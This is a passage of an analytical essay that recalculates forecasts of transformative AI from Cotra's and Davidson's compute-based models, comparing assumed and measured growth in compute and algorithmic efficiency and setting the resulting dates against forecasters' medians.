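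With the original inputs, effective compute grew about 2.5× a year. World output grew by 3% a year, the share of output spent on chips by 19%, and the share of chips used for the largest run by 55%, so spending on the largest run grew 1.9× a year. Research made algorithms about 1.24× as efficient each year, and slow hardware progress accounted for the rest. Crox replaced the 2.5× with 12×, based on annual growth of at least 4× in physical compute and 3× in algorithmic efficiency. In Davidson's equations, each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so to get 3×, Crox had to assume that effort would grow 2.4× a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). Research effort could hardly grow that fast for long, which is one reason to prefer the scenarios in which progress slows.

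For the revised starting point, Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Training them had taken the equivalent of roughly 10²⁷ FLOP using 2022 methods. Davidson had put the compute gap between 1% and 100% automation at six orders of magnitude, so full automation would take about 2×10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. The revised starting point in effect lowers the compute requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude.

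Faster growth alone brings the date forward by about five years, and the lower requirement alone by eight. Together they bring it forward by 11 years rather than 13, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed. A rough check gives a similar date. Growth from 10²⁷ in late 2024 to 2×10³² is 5.3 orders of magnitude, which takes 4.9 years at 12× a year and ends in late 2029. The model's date is about a year earlier because it includes AI's help with the research.

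The 2.5% figure is a judgment, although Crox cited tests by METR and interviews with AI researchers. It doesn't affect the date much. A true figure of 1% would raise the requirement to 5×10³² FLOP, adding about four months at 12× growth a year. A gap of eight orders of magnitude instead of six would add nearly two years. Crox's conservative scenario, which combines the lower starting figure, the wider gap and much slower growth, reaches full automation in the mid-2030s. The aggressive scenario has AI automating all tasks by the end of 2026, which is not going to happen.

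### Measured and assumed growth

Alexander uses Crox's work to explain why Cotra's forecast now looks about 20 years too late. He concludes that Cotra and Davidson were close on the growth of spending and of computation per dollar but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming 30% a year when the measured rate was 200%. He attributes the error to Cotra's reliance on AlexNet, whose score had become easy to reach.

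Alexander states that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6× annual growth in effective compute while the measured rate was 10.7×. The 3.6× appears to be a slip. In his breakdown, it is the measured growth in physical compute, which multiplied by 3.0× for algorithms gives about 10.7×. The assumed rates multiply to much less:

1.41 (spending) × 1.32 (computation per dollar) × 1.30 (algorithms) = 2.42

That agrees with the 2.5× that Crox found in Davidson's model. The measured rates of 10.7× and 12× differ because Alexander multiplied separate estimates of spending, price and run length, while Crox used direct measurements of training compute.

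Alexander puts the gap between 2020's models and transformative AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. At a growth rate of 3.6× a year, closing it takes about 22 years, which would have put Cotra's median near 2042. At 2.42× it takes 31 years, until 2051, which is within a year of her result. At 10.7× it takes 12 years, until around the start of 2032.

| Rates corrected | Growth in effective compute | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
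|---|---|---|
| None | 2.42× | 31 |
| Algorithms only | 5.6× | 16 |
| Physical compute only | 4.7× | 18 |
| Both | 10.7× | 12 |

By this measure, algorithms account for only slightly more of the error than compute does, so Alexander goes too far in saying that they were "where all the action was". His comparison is also a little unfair to Cotra, whose slow growth rates for compute applied only after 2025. Before then, her assumptions imply growth of about 5× a year, which is what Epoch AI later measured.

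Comparing levels in 2025 supports Alexander's conclusion better. Grok 4 came out five years after Cotra finished her report. If algorithmic efficiency grew 3× a year over that period, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, 3⁵ (243) times its actual compute. Cotra's assumptions for the medium-horizon anchor imply 2.3×10²⁷, about 50 times less, and nearly all of the shortfall comes from algorithms. For that anchor, she capped algorithmic gains at a thousandfold by 2100, a limit developers would reach by late 2026 at 3× a year.

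Alexander also recalls that Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, criticized Cotra for entering single values for prices and efficiency instead of distributions. Even the 16-month halving time from her own main source would have changed the result considerably. At that rate, effective compute would grow 3.1× a year and cover twelve orders of magnitude by 2044. A model that gave some weight to that rate, and some to faster progress, would have put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 above 8%.

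### Growth rate against requirement

Much of the argument over Cotra's report concerned the anchors. The table shows how much they matter by varying the compute requirement to three orders of magnitude below and above Alexander's figure of twelve orders of magnitude.

| Growth in effective compute | Years for 9 orders of magnitude | Years for 12 | Years for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.42× | 23 | 31 | 39 |
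| 3.6× | 16 | 22 | 27 |
| 10.7× | 9 | 12 | 15 |

Correcting the growth rate from 2.42× to 10.7× per year brings the middle date forward by about 20 years. A thousandfold error in the compute requirement changes the date by eight years at the slower rate and three years at the faster one. The choice between these two rates therefore affects the date more than a thousandfold disagreement about the requirement does.

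Alexander concludes that the choice of horizon length barely affects the forecast. At the measured rate, that is true of a thousandfold difference, but the short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart. Growth by that factor takes 18 years at Cotra's assumed rate and seven years at the measured rate. Removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one leaves the model's median stable only because that anchor is in the middle.

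Alexander also confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's horizon length when he argues that METR's results rule out an anchor measured in seconds, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and has not transformed the world. Cotra's short-horizon anchor concerns the length of training examples, and its median is 10³¹ FLOP. If effective compute has kept growing 15× a year since Grok 4, the largest training run at the end of 2026 is equivalent to about 7×10³⁰ FLOP, just below that median. The next two years will therefore test this anchor, but nothing has ruled it out so far. The evidence against the lifetime anchor is stronger, since Grok 4 already exceeded its median about twelvefold.

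### What a compute slowdown does to the dates

Starting the forecast from Grok 4 instead of 2020 avoids estimating growth that has already happened. In 2020 terms, Grok 4 was 5.4 orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon median. If effective compute grows 15× a year from July 2025, it reaches that median by early 2030. At the 2.42× a year that Cotra assumed for later years, it takes until 2039. Progress up to 2025 therefore accounts for more than half of the difference between 2052 and 2030, and the rest depends on future growth.

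The efficiency estimate affects both the starting point and the later growth. The date becomes late 2031 at 2× a year, the low end of the usual range, and early 2028 at 6×.

Physical compute probably can't grow 5× a year much beyond early 2028. Crox's central scenario allows for this by reducing growth in physical compute from about 4× a year to 2.5× by 2030, and growth in efficiency from 3× to 2.25×. The next table keeps growth at 15× a year until January 2028, then slows the growth of physical compute more abruptly. It also shows what happens if efficiency gains slow in proportion, as they would if they depended entirely on compute.

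| Growth in physical compute from 2028 | Requirement 3×10³⁴, efficiency stays at 3× | Requirement 3×10³⁴, efficiency slows too | Requirement 3×10³⁷, efficiency stays at 3× | Requirement 3×10³⁷, efficiency slows too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (no slowdown) | 2030 | 2030 | 2032 | 2032 |
| 2.5× (growth in chip sales) | 2030 | 2031 | 2034 | 2036 |
| 1.5× (chip price-performance only) | 2031 | 2036 | 2036 | 2046 |

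With the lower requirement, even a severe slowdown in compute growth delays the forecast by less than two years if algorithms keep improving at their old rate, because most of the growth comes before 2028. If algorithmic progress slows as well, the delay is about six years. Whitfill and colleagues found a delay between these two, four years, for a one-month time horizon.

A slowdown also makes the size of the compute requirement matter more. Raising the requirement a thousandfold adds about two and a half years if growth continues at 15× a year, but ten years if compute and algorithms both slow as much as in the last row. But a requirement of 3×10³¹ FLOP would be met in mid-2027, before any of these slowdowns begins.

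All of these are dates when someone could afford the training run. Cotra warned that developers might also lack suitable data or training environments, and that regulation or a crisis could delay them. She thought these problems made her model too optimistic about the near future, but that it was too pessimistic about later decades, because researchers would have had time to find cheaper methods.

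### Forecasters' own dates

Many forecasters still expect later dates than these recalculations suggest. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports median forecasts of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters for when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100.

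The institute's milestone, AI beating strong professionals in every office job, differs from the others. Cotra's 2022 definition requires only that AI automate most of AI research, which could happen years earlier. Davidson's full automation is closer to the institute's, but it counts tasks that AI could perform after up to a year of adapting the work to it. Respondents also had to assume that the milestone arrives this century, so the institute's medians are earlier than they would be if respondents could answer "never".

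Superforecasters have disagreed with compute-based models before. When Hadshar put their 2022 predictions into Cotra's model, it gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Asked directly, they gave 3.75%, with transformative AI defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Since the model already used their own predictions of how its inputs would grow, they must have doubted that affordable compute would be enough, or that AI would speed up economic growth so much.

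Compute forecasts can still produce a date in the late 2040s, but only with pessimistic inputs. The 2046 date in the table above depends on a compute requirement of 3×10³⁷ FLOP, growth in physical compute that slows in 2028 to the rate of improvement in chip price-performance, and algorithmic progress that slows along with it. Someone who accepts only one or two of these assumptions needs a reason other than compute, such as a shortage of training data for many occupations, to expect the institute's milestone as late as 2047.
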